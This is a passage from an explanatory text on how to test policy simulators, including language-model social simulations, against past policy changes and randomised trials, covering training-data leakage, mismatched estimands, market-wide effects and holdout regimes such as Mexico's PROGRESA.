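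The council also has to decide whether to score simulators on the change that happened or the change that the policy caused. Suppose a new factory opened in the same year and added 1 to revenue, so that the 30% rate raised 27 but would have raised 26 without the factory. A simulator that left out the factory and predicted 26 would be exactly right about the tax but would miss the recorded revenue by 1. Another simulator that underestimated how many people would leave could predict 27 and match the records exactly. Scoring the change the policy caused, or treatment effect, therefore requires an estimate of what revenue would have been without the tax rise. If that estimate comes from extending an earlier trend, the council is partly scoring one model against another.

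### Leakage

A rule-based simulator contains only what its programmer put in, but a language model is trained on a large amount of text, up to a date called its training cutoff. If the policy change came before that date, the text may include the results. Leakage means that a model's training data or inputs contain information about the outcome.

A model's training data can hint at the outcome of a past policy even if it doesn't contain the exact answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) points out that later events shape both the outcome and everything people write afterwards. For example, a model that never read the town's accounts might still have read that two schools closed and the mayor resigned.

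Zhang and Stadie treat a leaky forecast as a blend:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Suppose a model has absorbed part of the answer, so that its forecast is a weighted average of an honest forecast and the actual outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and its weight, w, is the share of the answer the model has absorbed, from 0 to 1. The penalty for a forecast is its squared distance from the outcome. If an honest forecaster gives a 40% chance that revenue will rise, and it rises, the penalty is 0.6², or 0.36. A model that has absorbed half the answer (w = 0.5) says 70%, which reduces the penalty by three-quarters, to 0.09. The weighted average is an assumption, but it explains why even a vague memory of the outcome can inflate a score so much. It also implies that leakage inflates scores most when the outcome surprised people and the press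 covered it heavily. Those are often the policy changes that researchers most want to replay.

The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on events from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions whose answers came after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, although they could not have memorised the answers. Models know more about the world close to their cutoff, and this legitimate knowledge goes stale. Zhang and Stadie prove that no one can tell from the scores alone whether memorisation or fresher knowledge is the cause, so a model that does equally well on events before and after its cutoff may be leaking too.

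Information from outside the backtest can separate leakage from legitimate knowledge. Legitimate knowledge fades gradually, so a sudden loss of accuracy at the training cutoff points to leakage. A second model that cannot have seen the answers can also show how much accuracy would change with the age of the questions alone. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage in current models. They found no significant leakage, at the cutoffs they tested, in five models that looked suspicious on the usual check. So leakage does not invalidate every backtest, but both methods need many dated questions, and a backtest of policy changes may have only a handful.

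### Keeping the outcome out

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it learned after the frozen date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models on about 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions they could have seen answered in training than on later ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap overall, and 91% for business questions, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, where most public policy belongs. Some of the remaining 52% may reflect the legitimate recent knowledge that Zhang and Stadie describe, so leakage alone probably accounts for less than that. Over 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to later events, so reading it can't establish that a backtest was free of leakage.

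A more reliable method is to use a model trained only on text from before the policy change. Researchers have built some models like this. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) includes one trained on no text written after 1999. They are small because training a model from scratch on filtered text is expensive. Kelly (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, reached 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and came close to the performance of ordinary models of similar size, though a gap remained on several tasks. But ordinary models of that size are far weaker than the leading ones. If the council tested a small model and then used a large one as its simulator, a pass by the small model would be little evidence that the large one is accurate.

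An old commercial model may also know about events after its stated cutoff. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a test of forecasts about AI legislation, mainly used a version of GPT-3.5 with a stated cutoff of September 2021. When questioned directly, the model produced four of six facts from 2023 or later.

Researchers can instead keep the current model and replay only changes that came after its cutoff. The main drawback is that there are few such changes, and fewest for the newest models. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) mostly tested employment forecasts on dates after the models' cutoffs, accepting low statistical power as a result. The shortage is worse for policies because their outcomes take time. Le and colleagues wanted recent bills that had definitely failed, but a bill in the US Congress fails only when the session ends, which can take two years. They found three usable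 failures and set aside 68 forecasts until January 2027.

Even when the event is recent, the inputs can reveal its outcome. If the simulator can search the web, the search must also stop at the frozen date. *OracleProto* (2026) warns that the wording of a question can reveal the answer, and that newspapers sometimes report a result before its official date. In one case, a report of a motor race in Monaco appeared on the last day the models could search.

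The remaining option is to disguise the case by removing names and dates, in the hope that the model will reason about it without recognising it. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, doubt that this works, since a model can often infer the case from the remaining details. For example, a model could easily identify London from a prompt about a capital city that started charging drivers £5 a day to enter its centre. *MemTrial* (2026) tested disguise on investment decisions. With the dates hidden, GPT-4.1 mini still outperformed an equal split between assets in periods before its cutoff and underperformed it afterwards.

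Removing more detail makes a case harder to recognize, but it also removes information that a forecaster could legitimately use. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had language models predict cuts in companies' credit ratings from financial texts. The models did significantly worse when the texts were anonymized. Leakage did not explain the difference, and the missing names and figures had been useful evidence. A simulator can therefore do badly on a disguised backtest even if it would have done well with the full facts.

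### Five rule changes on Weibo

On the Chinese social network Weibo, users can write notes that correct or add to other people's posts, which the platform reviews before showing them. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, used this system to build a set of tests called NoteHabitat. Weibo announced five changes to the system between November 2023 and October 2025. One let more people write notes, and another paid writers 5 to 50 yuan for an approved note.

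For each change, Fan and colleagues asked about four outcomes: how many notes people submitted, how many people contributed, how many notes the platform displayed, and how much readers engaged with them. They asked about each outcome over the first two weeks and over days 29 to 90, which made 40 questions in total. The possible answers were increase, decrease and stable. Forecasters saw the text of the new rule and up to 90 days of activity from before the change, but nothing from after it.

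| Forecaster | Share correct |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.667 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.533 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.517 |
| Twelve people familiar with the system, on average | 0.500 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.392 |

Fan and colleagues report no simple baselines, but readers can calculate some from their answer key. "Stable" was correct for 13 of the 40 questions, so a forecaster who always predicted no change would have scored 0.325. Always answering "increase" would have scored 0.40. GPT-6 Astra scored well above both.

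The 40 questions amount to far fewer than 40 separate tests, because they cover only five policy changes. A change that brings in more contributors, for example, will usually bring in more notes as well. Of the 16 increases, 13 followed two of the changes, the one that widened eligibility and the one that introduced payments. Someone who answered "increase" to every question about those two changes and "stable" to everything else would have got 24 right, a score of 0.60. Two good judgments could therefore account for most of GPT-6 Astra's score. That doesn't make the score unimpressive, since such a rule is easy to devise once the answers are known.

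The answers used to score the predictions are also partly estimates. Fan and colleagues compared actual activity with a statistical projection of what would have happened without the change, and counted activity within 20% of the projection as stable. They chose the 20% threshold after looking at how many questions would fall into each category. They say that the comparison can't show that the rules caused the difference, and they could not confirm when one of the five changes took effect.

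Leakage is also possible. Fan and colleagues do not discuss training cutoffs, and a recent model may well have been trained on text about events from 2023 and 2024. It probably hasn't memorised daily counts of notes, but it could answer several of the questions just from news that payments had set off a rush of contributors. The human forecasters, who knew the system, might have remembered such news as well.

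In a second test, the language models proposed settings for a rule-based simulation of contributors, which then forecast daily activity rather than only the direction of change. Averaged over the five changes, the correlation between forecast and actual activity ranged from −0.10 to 0.16, depending on the model and the outcome (a perfect match would score 1). Fan and colleagues calibrated the simulations on the first 10 or 30 days after each change and scored them only on the days that followed. Even with this advantage, which a proper backtest would not allow, the simulations missed most of the peaks and reversals.

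A smooth forecast can miss every daily swing, and so have a weak daily correlation, but still be close to the right average. That would be good enough for an annual budget, but not for a platform deciding how many reviewers it needs on a particular day.

### Forecasts about AI legislation

Le and colleagues also tested whether predictions got the direction of an effect right, this time for the people and organisations that a law affects. In their main test, they gave a language model an AI policy from 2024 or later and a list of affected groups, such as chipmakers or regulators, and asked it to predict whether each group would benefit or suffer. Human annotators had coded the correct answers from documents. The score averages performance on the two answers. A perfect score is 1, and always giving the more common answer would score 0.39.

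A single prompt that covered all the groups together scored 0.77. When Le and colleagues gave each group its own agent, which answered without seeing the others' answers, the score fell to 0.65. It was 0.64 after the agents read each other's answers once, and 0.70 after three rounds of messages. They say this is because gains and losses are often relative. A rule that restricts platforms may help consumers and courts, and an agent that considers only its own group easily misses this.

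Leakage probably doesn't explain the 0.77, which came from the old GPT-3.5 model, because two models with later training cutoffs scored only 0.71. Given this result, we shouldn't assume that a simulated society forecasts better than a single question. A backtest of an elaborate simulator should include the single question as a baseline.

Le and colleagues also tried to predict whether a measure would pass. A baseline forecast that used only the jurisdiction scored 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It did well because most AI bills in the US Congress fail, while many of the measures recorded elsewhere were adopted. The language model scored 0.80 from the bill alone and 0.89 when it also had a list of earlier events. A version with many agents reached 0.96, but Le and colleagues discount that figure as contaminated.

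The score of 0.89 is only 0.03 higher than the baseline, which uses only the jurisdiction a bill came from. Another test used only US bills and showed the models just the titles, because most of the summaries revealed the outcome. Scores dropped to between 0.51 and 0.55. This drop doesn't prove that leakage produced the earlier scores, because titles contain little information and the models could no longer use differences between jurisdictions. But together, the results provide very little evidence that these models can tell which bills will pass.

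### A simulated population in the pandemic

Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, tried to predict how much people in the United Arab Emirates moved around during the Covid pandemic. They used a language model to simulate ten invented residents. For each date, the model took a resident's description and an index of how strict government restrictions were, and output the probability that the resident would go to work, use public transport and so on.

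Koaik and colleagues averaged the ten answers and converted them into changes in activity, using a straight-line formula for each type of place. They fitted these formulas to data from April 2020 to March 2021 and tested the resulting predictions on ten dates from October 2021 onwards. They compared these predictions with those of a statistical model trained on past restrictions. Activity is measured as a percentage change from its pre-pandemic level, and the table shows the typical error in percentage points.

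| Place | Statistical model | Simulated population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Public transport | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

The simulated population's average error was 20.7% lower than the statistical model's. But it did worse in three of the six categories, and the overall gain depends entirely on workplaces. Without them, its average error is 29.4, against 24.9 for the statistical model. The statistical model's error of 70 points on workplaces suggests that it failed there, which makes it a poor baseline for that category. Koaik and colleagues list a simpler baseline, which assumes that tomorrow will look like today, but they do not report its results.

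Koaik and colleagues' strict separation of dates protects only the straight-line formulas from hindsight. Google released the language model they used, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, in 2025, and every prompt included the date, so the model could have drawn on years of writing about the pandemic. They mention the risk of anachronism but do not test for it.

They then varied the restrictions index for 15 April 2020. At the actual value of 90, the simulation had 93% of people staying at home. At 60 it gave 73%, and at 100 it gave 95%. They count this as a success because stricter rules kept more people at home and the response levelled off near the top. However, 50% or 85% at an index of 60 would have passed the same test, and nobody knows the true figure because the restrictions that day were not at 60. The date also falls within the period they used for calibration.

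Koaik and colleagues acknowledge that such counterfactuals are "not causally identified" from observational data. In April 2020, people faced strict rules and a frightening new virus at the same time. If fear kept many of them at home, relaxing the rules would have changed less than the simulation implies. A simulator could predict movement well throughout the pandemic without separating their effects, as long as rules and fear rose and fell together.

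### The charge of retrodiction

Wu, Peng and colleagues complain that the predictions of social simulations are often "mere retrodictions of existing patterns", meaning they reproduce the past and don't generalise to the future. This criticism is fair when a language model may have read about the outcome. It is less fair to a clean backtest, in which the simulator has to predict an outcome it had no access to.

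But the researchers do know what happened after the policy changed. They can try a dozen prompts and publish the one that worked, or choose the scoring rules after seeing the results. Freezing the simulator in step 3 prevents this only if outsiders can verify that the researchers did it. The council could have someone else hold the outcome data, in line with Luo and colleagues' call for independent validation. Recording a forecast before a new policy begins removes the problem, but the researchers then have to wait for the results.

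Even success in a clean backtest may not generalise to untried policies, and how much this matters depends on which past changes the researchers replayed. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts the direction of revenue after five tax rises. A simulator that is right only 55% of the time would manage this about once in twenty tries, so five successes are encouraging but not conclusive. Testing the simulator on fifty different rises would add much more evidence than asking it fifty questions about the same five.

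If those five rises were each about five points, from rates in the twenties, the council has some reason to trust the simulator on a rise from 30% to 35%, and more if the simulator also beat the continued trend and got the size and timing right. But the replays add hardly any reason to trust it at 60%, because residents would face a jump six times as large and might conclude that the council had changed its whole approach to tax. Replays from towns that had made large, sudden increases would be better evidence, and so would a test that withheld an entire policy regime. Replaying the town's own rises can't help the council choose between simulators A and B, because they agree at every rate it has tried.

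## Natural experiments and trials as test targets

The backtests described so far mostly score a simulator against what happened after a policy change. Other events also affect those outcomes, so a treatment effect is a better target. Researchers have four main designs for estimating treatment effects.

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the policy. The groups with and without the policy are then alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so any later difference too large to be due to chance comes from the policy.

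The other three designs use natural experiments, real events that exposed some people and not others to a policy almost at random. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a place that adopted a policy with the change over the same period in a place that didn't. If the tax base fell by 5 in the town that adopted the policy and by 1 in a neighboring town, the estimated effect is a fall of 4, provided both tax bases would have changed by the same amount without the policy.

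Regression discontinuity uses a cut-off in the rules. If households with incomes below $30,000 get a rebate, those on $29,900 and $30,100 are nearly identical except for the rebate. A jump in behaviour at the cut-off is therefore an estimate of the rebate's effect.

An instrumental variable is something that pushes some people towards a policy and doesn't affect the outcome in any other way, such as a lottery for places on a training course. If winning raises attendance by 50 percentage points and average earnings by $500, attending raises earnings by an average of $1,000. This average applies only to people who attend because they won.

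### LaLonde's test

*Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) did the most to establish the practice of judging a method by whether it can recover a trial's result. It tested statistical methods rather than simulators, but the same procedure works for both.

LaLonde started from a trial of National Supported Work, an American programme that gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training and then helped them find work. The participants included women on welfare, former offenders and men who had dropped out of high school. The trial assigned places at random, so its results were a credible benchmark. The programme raised later annual earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men.

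He then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national datasets, which is roughly what an economist without a trial would have had to use. He applied the standard statistical adjustments of the time to see whether they would reproduce the benchmark. They mostly did not, and the estimates varied widely. Many were large and negative, as if the training had cut people's earnings.

The men in the programme had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while the men in the two replacement groups had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. The adjustments failed to make up for such differences. Imbens and Xu (2024) report in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the models that came close to the trial's result. Such tests can't show which of simulators A and B is more accurate either, since both fit the town's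 records perfectly.

In 1999, the economists Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalyzed the data, comparing the trainees only with people from similar backgrounds, and got close to the trial's result. Imbens and Xu agree that this kind of matching helps, and they find that modern methods give similar estimates once the groups are comparable. But the estimates generally fail a placebo test, in which the researcher estimates the training's effect on something it can't have changed, such as earnings before it began. The true effect there is zero, so a clear estimated effect suggests that the groups still differ in some way that nobody recorded.

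A council that borrows a benchmark from a natural experiment should therefore check how accurate the benchmark is. The economist Jeffrey Smith (2000) cites evidence that the assumptions behind difference-in-differences fit job training very poorly. People often join a course just after losing a job, when their earnings would have partly recovered anyway, and the method can attribute that recovery to the course. A simulator that correctly predicted a small effect would then look too pessimistic. Trials avoid this problem, so they make better targets where they exist. The council can at least check whether a natural experiment passes a placebo test.

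### Asking the simulator the same question

Even a perfect trial measures only one quantity, its estimand. LaLonde's trial benchmark for men was $886. Dehejia and Wahba used only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, about 62% of LaLonde's trainees, and for them the benchmark was $1,794. The programme and outcome were the same, but the men in this smaller group had been out of work more often. A simulator's prediction of $1,800 would be almost exactly right for the smaller group but about twice the benchmark for LaLonde's full group of men.

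Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, say that a simulated effect should be compared with a human effect for the same population, manipulation and outcome. The two effects must also cover the same period. In the training example, the simulator might predict the effect of attending the course when the study measured the effect of being offered a place. If attending adds $1,000 to earnings and half of those offered a place attend, the offer adds only $500 on average. It would also be a mismatch to compare two years of lost revenue with two weeks of it, or a resident's plan to move with an actual move.

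A mismatch can make a correct simulator look wrong. Suppose the town gives its tax rebate to households with incomes below $30,000, and the rebate makes poorer households much more likely to stay.

| Household income | Eligible households | Fall in the chance of leaving | Extra households that stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under $10,000 | 1,000 | 10 points | 100 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 1,000 | 6 points | 60 |
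| $20,000 to $30,000 | 1,000 | 2 points | 20 |

The rebate lowers the chance of leaving by 6 points on average and keeps 180 households in the town. A regression discontinuity study finds an effect of only 2 points because it compares households just below the $30,000 cutoff with those just above it. Against that estimate, a simulator that correctly predicts an average of 6 points for all eligible households appears to overestimate the effect threefold. A simulator that predicts 2 points for everyone appears perfect, even though it implies that the rebate keeps only 60 households in the town.

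The council can fix this by testing the first simulator on households just below $30,000. It predicts 2 points and passes. The second simulator passes too, so the matched test keeps the council from rejecting a good simulator but doesn't distinguish between the two. To choose between them, the council needs evidence about poorer households, perhaps from a second programme with a lower cut-off.

The study's estimate also has a margin of error. If the data are compatible with anything from 0 to 4 points, the council has no reason to prefer a simulator that predicts 2 over one that predicts 3. A single study can rule out simulators whose predictions are far off, but ranking the rest takes many studies.

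### Effects on the whole market

Smith calls evaluation methods like these "partial equilibrium", an economics term for analysis that looks at one group or market and holds the rest of the economy fixed. That is reasonable for a small programme but becomes a problem when the council wants to apply a policy to everyone.

Suppose a training course gets 20 more of its 100 trainees into work, but 15 of those jobs would otherwise have gone to other people in the city. A trial may measure an effect of 20 percentage points, even though total employment rises by only 5 people. If the city then trains everyone, the trainees compete with each other and lose much of their advantage. A simulator could match the trial exactly and still be badly wrong about the citywide programme.

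The town's tax raises the same difficulty. A rebate for a few households near an income cut-off hardly affects house prices. A 60% tax on everybody could lower prices across the town, which might keep some residents from selling and attract a few newcomers. It could also close the shops. The study at the cut-off, however precise, provides no evidence about these effects.

Wider effects can also bias the study's estimate. Suppose a tax rise shrinks the town's tax base by 5, of which 3 moves to the neighbouring town used for comparison. The neighbour's base grows by 3, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of −8, and a simulator that correctly predicts −5 appears too optimistic. If the simulator covers both towns, the council can repeat the study's calculation on the simulated figures, and a correct simulator would also give −8.

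A trial can capture more of these effects by assigning whole communities instead of individuals, as Mexico's PROGRESA trial of cash payments did with villages. PROGRESA's results include effects on prices and jobs within each village, but not any effect on wages if the whole country got the payments.

### GPT-4 and seventy survey experiments

In the *Nature* paper *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) applied LaLonde's procedure to a language model. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects in total. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which limits their freedom to pick flattering results afterwards.

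GPT-4 received the study materials and profiles of invented participants. The profiles gave each participant's age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* in the German newspaper taz. The model answered the survey questions as each person would, with and without the experimental message. The predicted effect was the difference between the average answers.

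The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier working paper on the project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 over 476 effects. Squaring that correlation shows that the predictions accounted for roughly 72% of the variation between effects.

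There is good evidence that the model was doing more than recalling results, although many of the experiments are public and leakage could have explained the high correlation. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff. Ashokkumar and colleagues also got high correlations from well-known models that anyone can download.

The predicted sizes were much less accurate. In a commentary on the paper, the economist Steve Bickley puts the predicted effects at around twice the real ones. A correlation doesn't measure that error. If three messages really change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a simulator predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the average error is 2 points, the same as if the simulator had predicted no effect for any message.

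This may partly explain why GPT-4 looks so good here when the language models in Li and Ji's climate study looked so poor. Li and Ji scored the size of the errors, and they used different models and a single subject. Predicting levels is a separate problem. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared simulated Americans with real ones on nearly 300 questions, and their answers differed by 12 percentage points on average, even though Pew used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

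The size of the effect matters to the council. Suppose a 60% tax would shrink the base by 30, from 90 to 60, as in simulator A. Revenue would rise from 27 to 36. A simulator that doubles the effect would predict that the base shrinks by 60, to 30, and that revenue falls to 18. The council would then reject a tax that would have raised more money, even though the simulator correctly predicted that the base would shrink.

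Halving every prediction would correct the overestimation only if the error were always twofold. The factor of two is an average from American survey experiments, and it may not apply to tax rates. According to taz, human forecasts show the same overestimation, so a similar correction might help experts too.

GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the real effects in a second collection, which covered 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large studies that test many treatments against each other. The correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Many treatments in a megastudy aim at the same outcome, and telling their effects apart is probably harder than telling a strong message in one experiment from a weak one in another. A council that wants to know which of several measures would best keep residents in the town faces this harder task.

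Combinations of measures may be even harder to predict, because one measure can change the effect of another. For example, a childcare subsidy might soften the response to a tax. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on interviews conducted by language models, summarises a project in which Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions between factors.

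### Sixty-seven marketing tests

Survey experiments measure what people say. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) used real behaviour instead, although only clicks, which take almost no effort. It took 67 comparisons from past marketing tests at a large online retailer. The tests randomly assigned each customer to see one version of a banner or similar display and recorded whether the customer clicked.

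For each comparison, Hut and Masoero built 1,000 agents from the profiles of real customers who had taken part. They used a general-purpose language model to simulate whether each agent would click on the old version and on the new one. Showing each agent both versions removed chance differences between two groups of agents and cut the statistical uncertainty by a factor of about 2.4.

The paper's main measure of direction, sign overlap, compares probabilities. If the real test gives a 90% chance that the new banner is better and the simulator gives 60%, the two differ by 0.3, so the overlap is 0.7. The average over all 67 comparisons was 0.70, and guessing would score 0.50, so the simulator was somewhat better than guessing at predicting which banners would do better.

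Hut and Masoero also turned each probability of improvement into a decision. They classed the new version as worth launching if the probability was above 66%, harmful if it was below 33%, and inconclusive otherwise. The simulator's decision matched the real test's in 41% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. With a standard error of 6 points, that gap could easily be luck.

The decisions were poor mainly because the simulated effects were too large, by several times the size of a typical real effect. A simulator that exaggerates every difference will seldom produce an inconclusive result, but about a third of the real tests were inconclusive. Hut and Masoero suggest that the agents respond more decisively than real customers. This seems plausible because the prompt asks the model about the banner, so it has to consider it, whereas a shopper may scroll past without noticing.

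They then tried to correct the overestimation using behaviour from before each test.

1. They simulated the earlier period, showing every agent the old version, and compared the simulated clicks with what the same customers had really done.
2. They fitted a formula that converts the simulator's inflated click rates into realistic ones.
3. They simulated the test itself and put the results through the same formula.

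After subtracting the part of the squared error due to noise in the real tests, they found that the rest fell about 77-fold on the 16 tests where they tried this. The typical error therefore fell roughly ninefold.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the real effects were small. If a new banner raises clicks by 1% and the simulator predicts 9%, the squared error is 64. Predicting no effect, which requires knowing nothing about the banner, gives a squared error of 1, a 64-fold improvement. Hut and Masoero don't report how well a forecast of zero would have done on the 16 tests, or whether the corrected simulator agreed with more of the launch decisions. So the formula may have made the predictions more useful, or it may mostly have shrunk them towards zero. Kutzner and colleagues advise evaluators to declare baselines in advance and not to settle for beating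 chance, which would have helped here.

The correction is still interesting for untried policies because it uses only data from before the change. A council knows how its residents behave at 30%, so it could fit such a formula without having seen anyone pay 60%. It would then have to assume that the simulator's errors follow the same pattern at 60% as at 30%. This is another invariance assumption, and the council can't test it with its present records. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more demanding form of calibration, which combines simulated answers with human data and makes its statistical assumptions explicit. But the council lacks the human data that would matter most, on how residents behave under a 60% tax.

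### From messages to taxes

A defender of the simulators could argue that these results are relevant to taxes and benefits because the council would otherwise consult experts. On the survey experiments, GPT-4 did about as well as pooled human forecasts, and Bickley notes that combining the two beat either alone. If the council would listen to a panel of forecasters about a new tax, it seems inconsistent to ignore a model that matches such forecasters wherever anyone has compared them.

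A defender of simulators can also point to field experiments, which observe people in ordinary life. According to *The AI interviewer*, a language model predicted results across 276 economics field experiments with about 78% accuracy. Messages are also part of most policies. People claim a benefit only if they have heard of it and understood the letter about it, so a simulator that ranks letters well already provides some useful information about benefits.

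A tax, unlike most messages, changes what people can afford. Answering a survey or clicking a link takes little effort, but leaving the town means selling a house and perhaps finding a new job. Kutzner and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that builds synthetic respondents, argue that agreement with survey answers can't show that a simulator predicts behaviour that takes substantial money or effort. People overstate what they would pay for things, and their reports of environmentally friendly behaviour match their actual behaviour only moderately. A model trained on what people write may wrongly predict that they will do what they say.

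For the town, this could produce errors in either direction. Many residents who say they would leave under a 60% tax would probably stay, so a simulator based on their stated plans would predict too small a tax base. But few people announce that they would start taking payment in cash, and a simulator that left this out would predict too large a tax base. The council can't learn how to correct for either mistake by doubling or halving the effect of a persuasive message.

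The field experiments only partly answer the objection. In the version of this test that *Simulating Public Opinion* describes, GPT-4 chose between possible results, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect. Its accuracy was lower for studies of gender and studies outside Western countries. The training data may also have included published experiments.

On present evidence, the critics are right about the size of the response to a 60% tax. The defenders have a good case for narrower uses, such as choosing which of several letters about the tax to test on real residents. Kutzner and colleagues complain that researchers often cite evidence from exploratory uses like this one to support forecasts about new policies.

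Better evidence could come from trials in which real money was at stake. Researchers could collect randomised trials of cash benefits, job subsidies and fines, and use a simulator to predict the effects for the same people over the same period. If it predicted the sizes of the effects correctly, including for trials that could not have been in its model's training data, the council would have a much stronger reason to rely on it than any number of banners. The council would still have to decide how closely a trial that gave some people a few hundred dollars resembles a tax that takes 60% from a whole town.

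## Withholding an entire policy regime

Most held-out tests use a random sample. If the council hid a random tenth of its household records and predicted them from the rest, the hidden households would have been taxed at the same three rates as the households used to build the simulator. A good score would show that the simulator works for new households under familiar rates. To test it on an unfamiliar rate, the council has to hide every record of households taxed at that rate.

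A holdout policy regime is a whole regime that modellers withhold while building a simulator and use only to test it. Keane and Wolpin (2007), in *Exploring the Usefulness of a Nonrandom Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, recommend such tests for models that forecast large changes. The withheld data must differ clearly from the rest in the aspect of policy that the modeller wants to forecast. For the town, that aspect is the tax rate, so withholding one neighbourhood's data would not be enough.

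The procedure has five steps.

1. The council chooses the regime and the outcome to predict before anyone builds the simulator. The regime should lie at the edge of the data, on the same side as the proposed policy. A town considering a higher tax should withhold its highest rate, because predicting 25% from 20% and 30% only fills a gap.
2. The modeller leaves that regime out of everything that shapes the simulator, including the choice between versions. Someone who fits two versions without the 30% year, then keeps the one that better matches that year, has used it to build the simulator.
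3. The modeller predicts the withheld regime once.
4. The council scores the prediction as in a backtest or, where a trial provides one, against the treatment effect.
5. The council reports how far the withheld regime was from the regimes used to build the simulator.

A backtest can withhold a policy regime by building the simulator from data collected before a policy changed and testing it on data collected afterwards, but other things can change between the two periods. The withheld data can instead come from a place that had a different policy in the same years, although places also differ in other ways. A randomised trial avoids both problems. The modeller can build the simulator from the group that did not receive the policy and test it on the group that did.

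### School payments in Mexico

The economist David Wise ran such a test in 1985. An American housing experiment had offered a rent subsidy to randomly chosen low-income families. Wise built a model of housing demand using data only from families who weren't offered the subsidy, predicted its effect, and compared the prediction with the experiment's result. Todd and Wolpin, who survey this kind of work in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2023), say they know of nobody who took up his approach before they did, about two decades later.

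The test used PROGRESA, the Mexican programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. Payments rose with the child's grade and, in secondary school, were higher for girls. These payments and the programme's other cash aid together came to about a quarter of an average family's income.

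In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, the working paper for a 2006 article, Todd and Wolpin (2003) tried to predict the effect of these payments using data from families who had not received them, either because they lived in the control villages or because the payments had not yet begun in the programme villages. In their model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from the age of 12, works for pay. The couple cares about income, schooling and children, and takes later years into account.

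The schools charged no fees, so the data contained no families who had faced a different price for schooling. But a family that sends a child to school gives up the wage the child could have earned, and those wages varied. The following example uses two invented families, with yearly amounts in pesos.

| | Family with the payment | Family without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parents' income | 12,000 | 14,000 |
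| Wage the child could earn | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Payment for attending school | 2,000 | 0 |
| Total if the child attends school | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Total if the child works | 18,000 | 18,000 |

Both families face the same choice. In general, a family with parental income y, child wage w and school payment b faces the same choice as a family with income y + b, child wage w − b and no payment. The modeller can therefore forecast how the first family would respond by studying the second. This approach applies Marschak's treatment of a first wage tax to schooling.

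The method assumes that parents respond to a payment for school exactly as they would to a lower child wage. If some parents felt ashamed to take government money, a model built only from families who had never been offered any would miss this. Todd and Wolpin also had to estimate what children who didn't work could have earned, because the surveys recorded wages only for those who did, about 8% of children aged 12 to 15. They relied partly on the distance to the nearest city, which they assumed affects children's wages but not how much parents value having a child at home. One could doubt this assumption, since life near a city may differ in other ways.

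### How well the predictions did

For children aged 12 to 15 in the programme villages, predicted attendance under the payments was within one percentage point of actual attendance, with both rates at about 75% for girls and 77% for boys. The trial's estimates of the payments' effect on girls' attendance ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the method of comparison, so a forecast of no effect would have been off by about 8 to 10 points. The predicted effect was 10.1 points.

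The model's predictions were worse for boys. It predicted that payments would affect them about as much as girls, but the trial's estimates were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. For this age group, the model's predictions of attendance without payments were usually a few points too low, so it tended to exaggerate the difference that payments make. Its predictions of attendance with payments were still close because these errors partly cancelled.

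The boys' result may also partly reflect the benchmark. Todd and Wolpin used only landless families who sold no crops, and in the full trial the effects for boys were about as large as for girls. The test sample had roughly 220 girls and 260 boys in this age group. With so few children, the attendance rate has a standard error of almost 3 points, so a match within one point involves some luck. Among children aged 14 and 15, actual attendance was 57.3% for girls and 61.2% for boys, compared with predictions of 51.3% and 65.6%.

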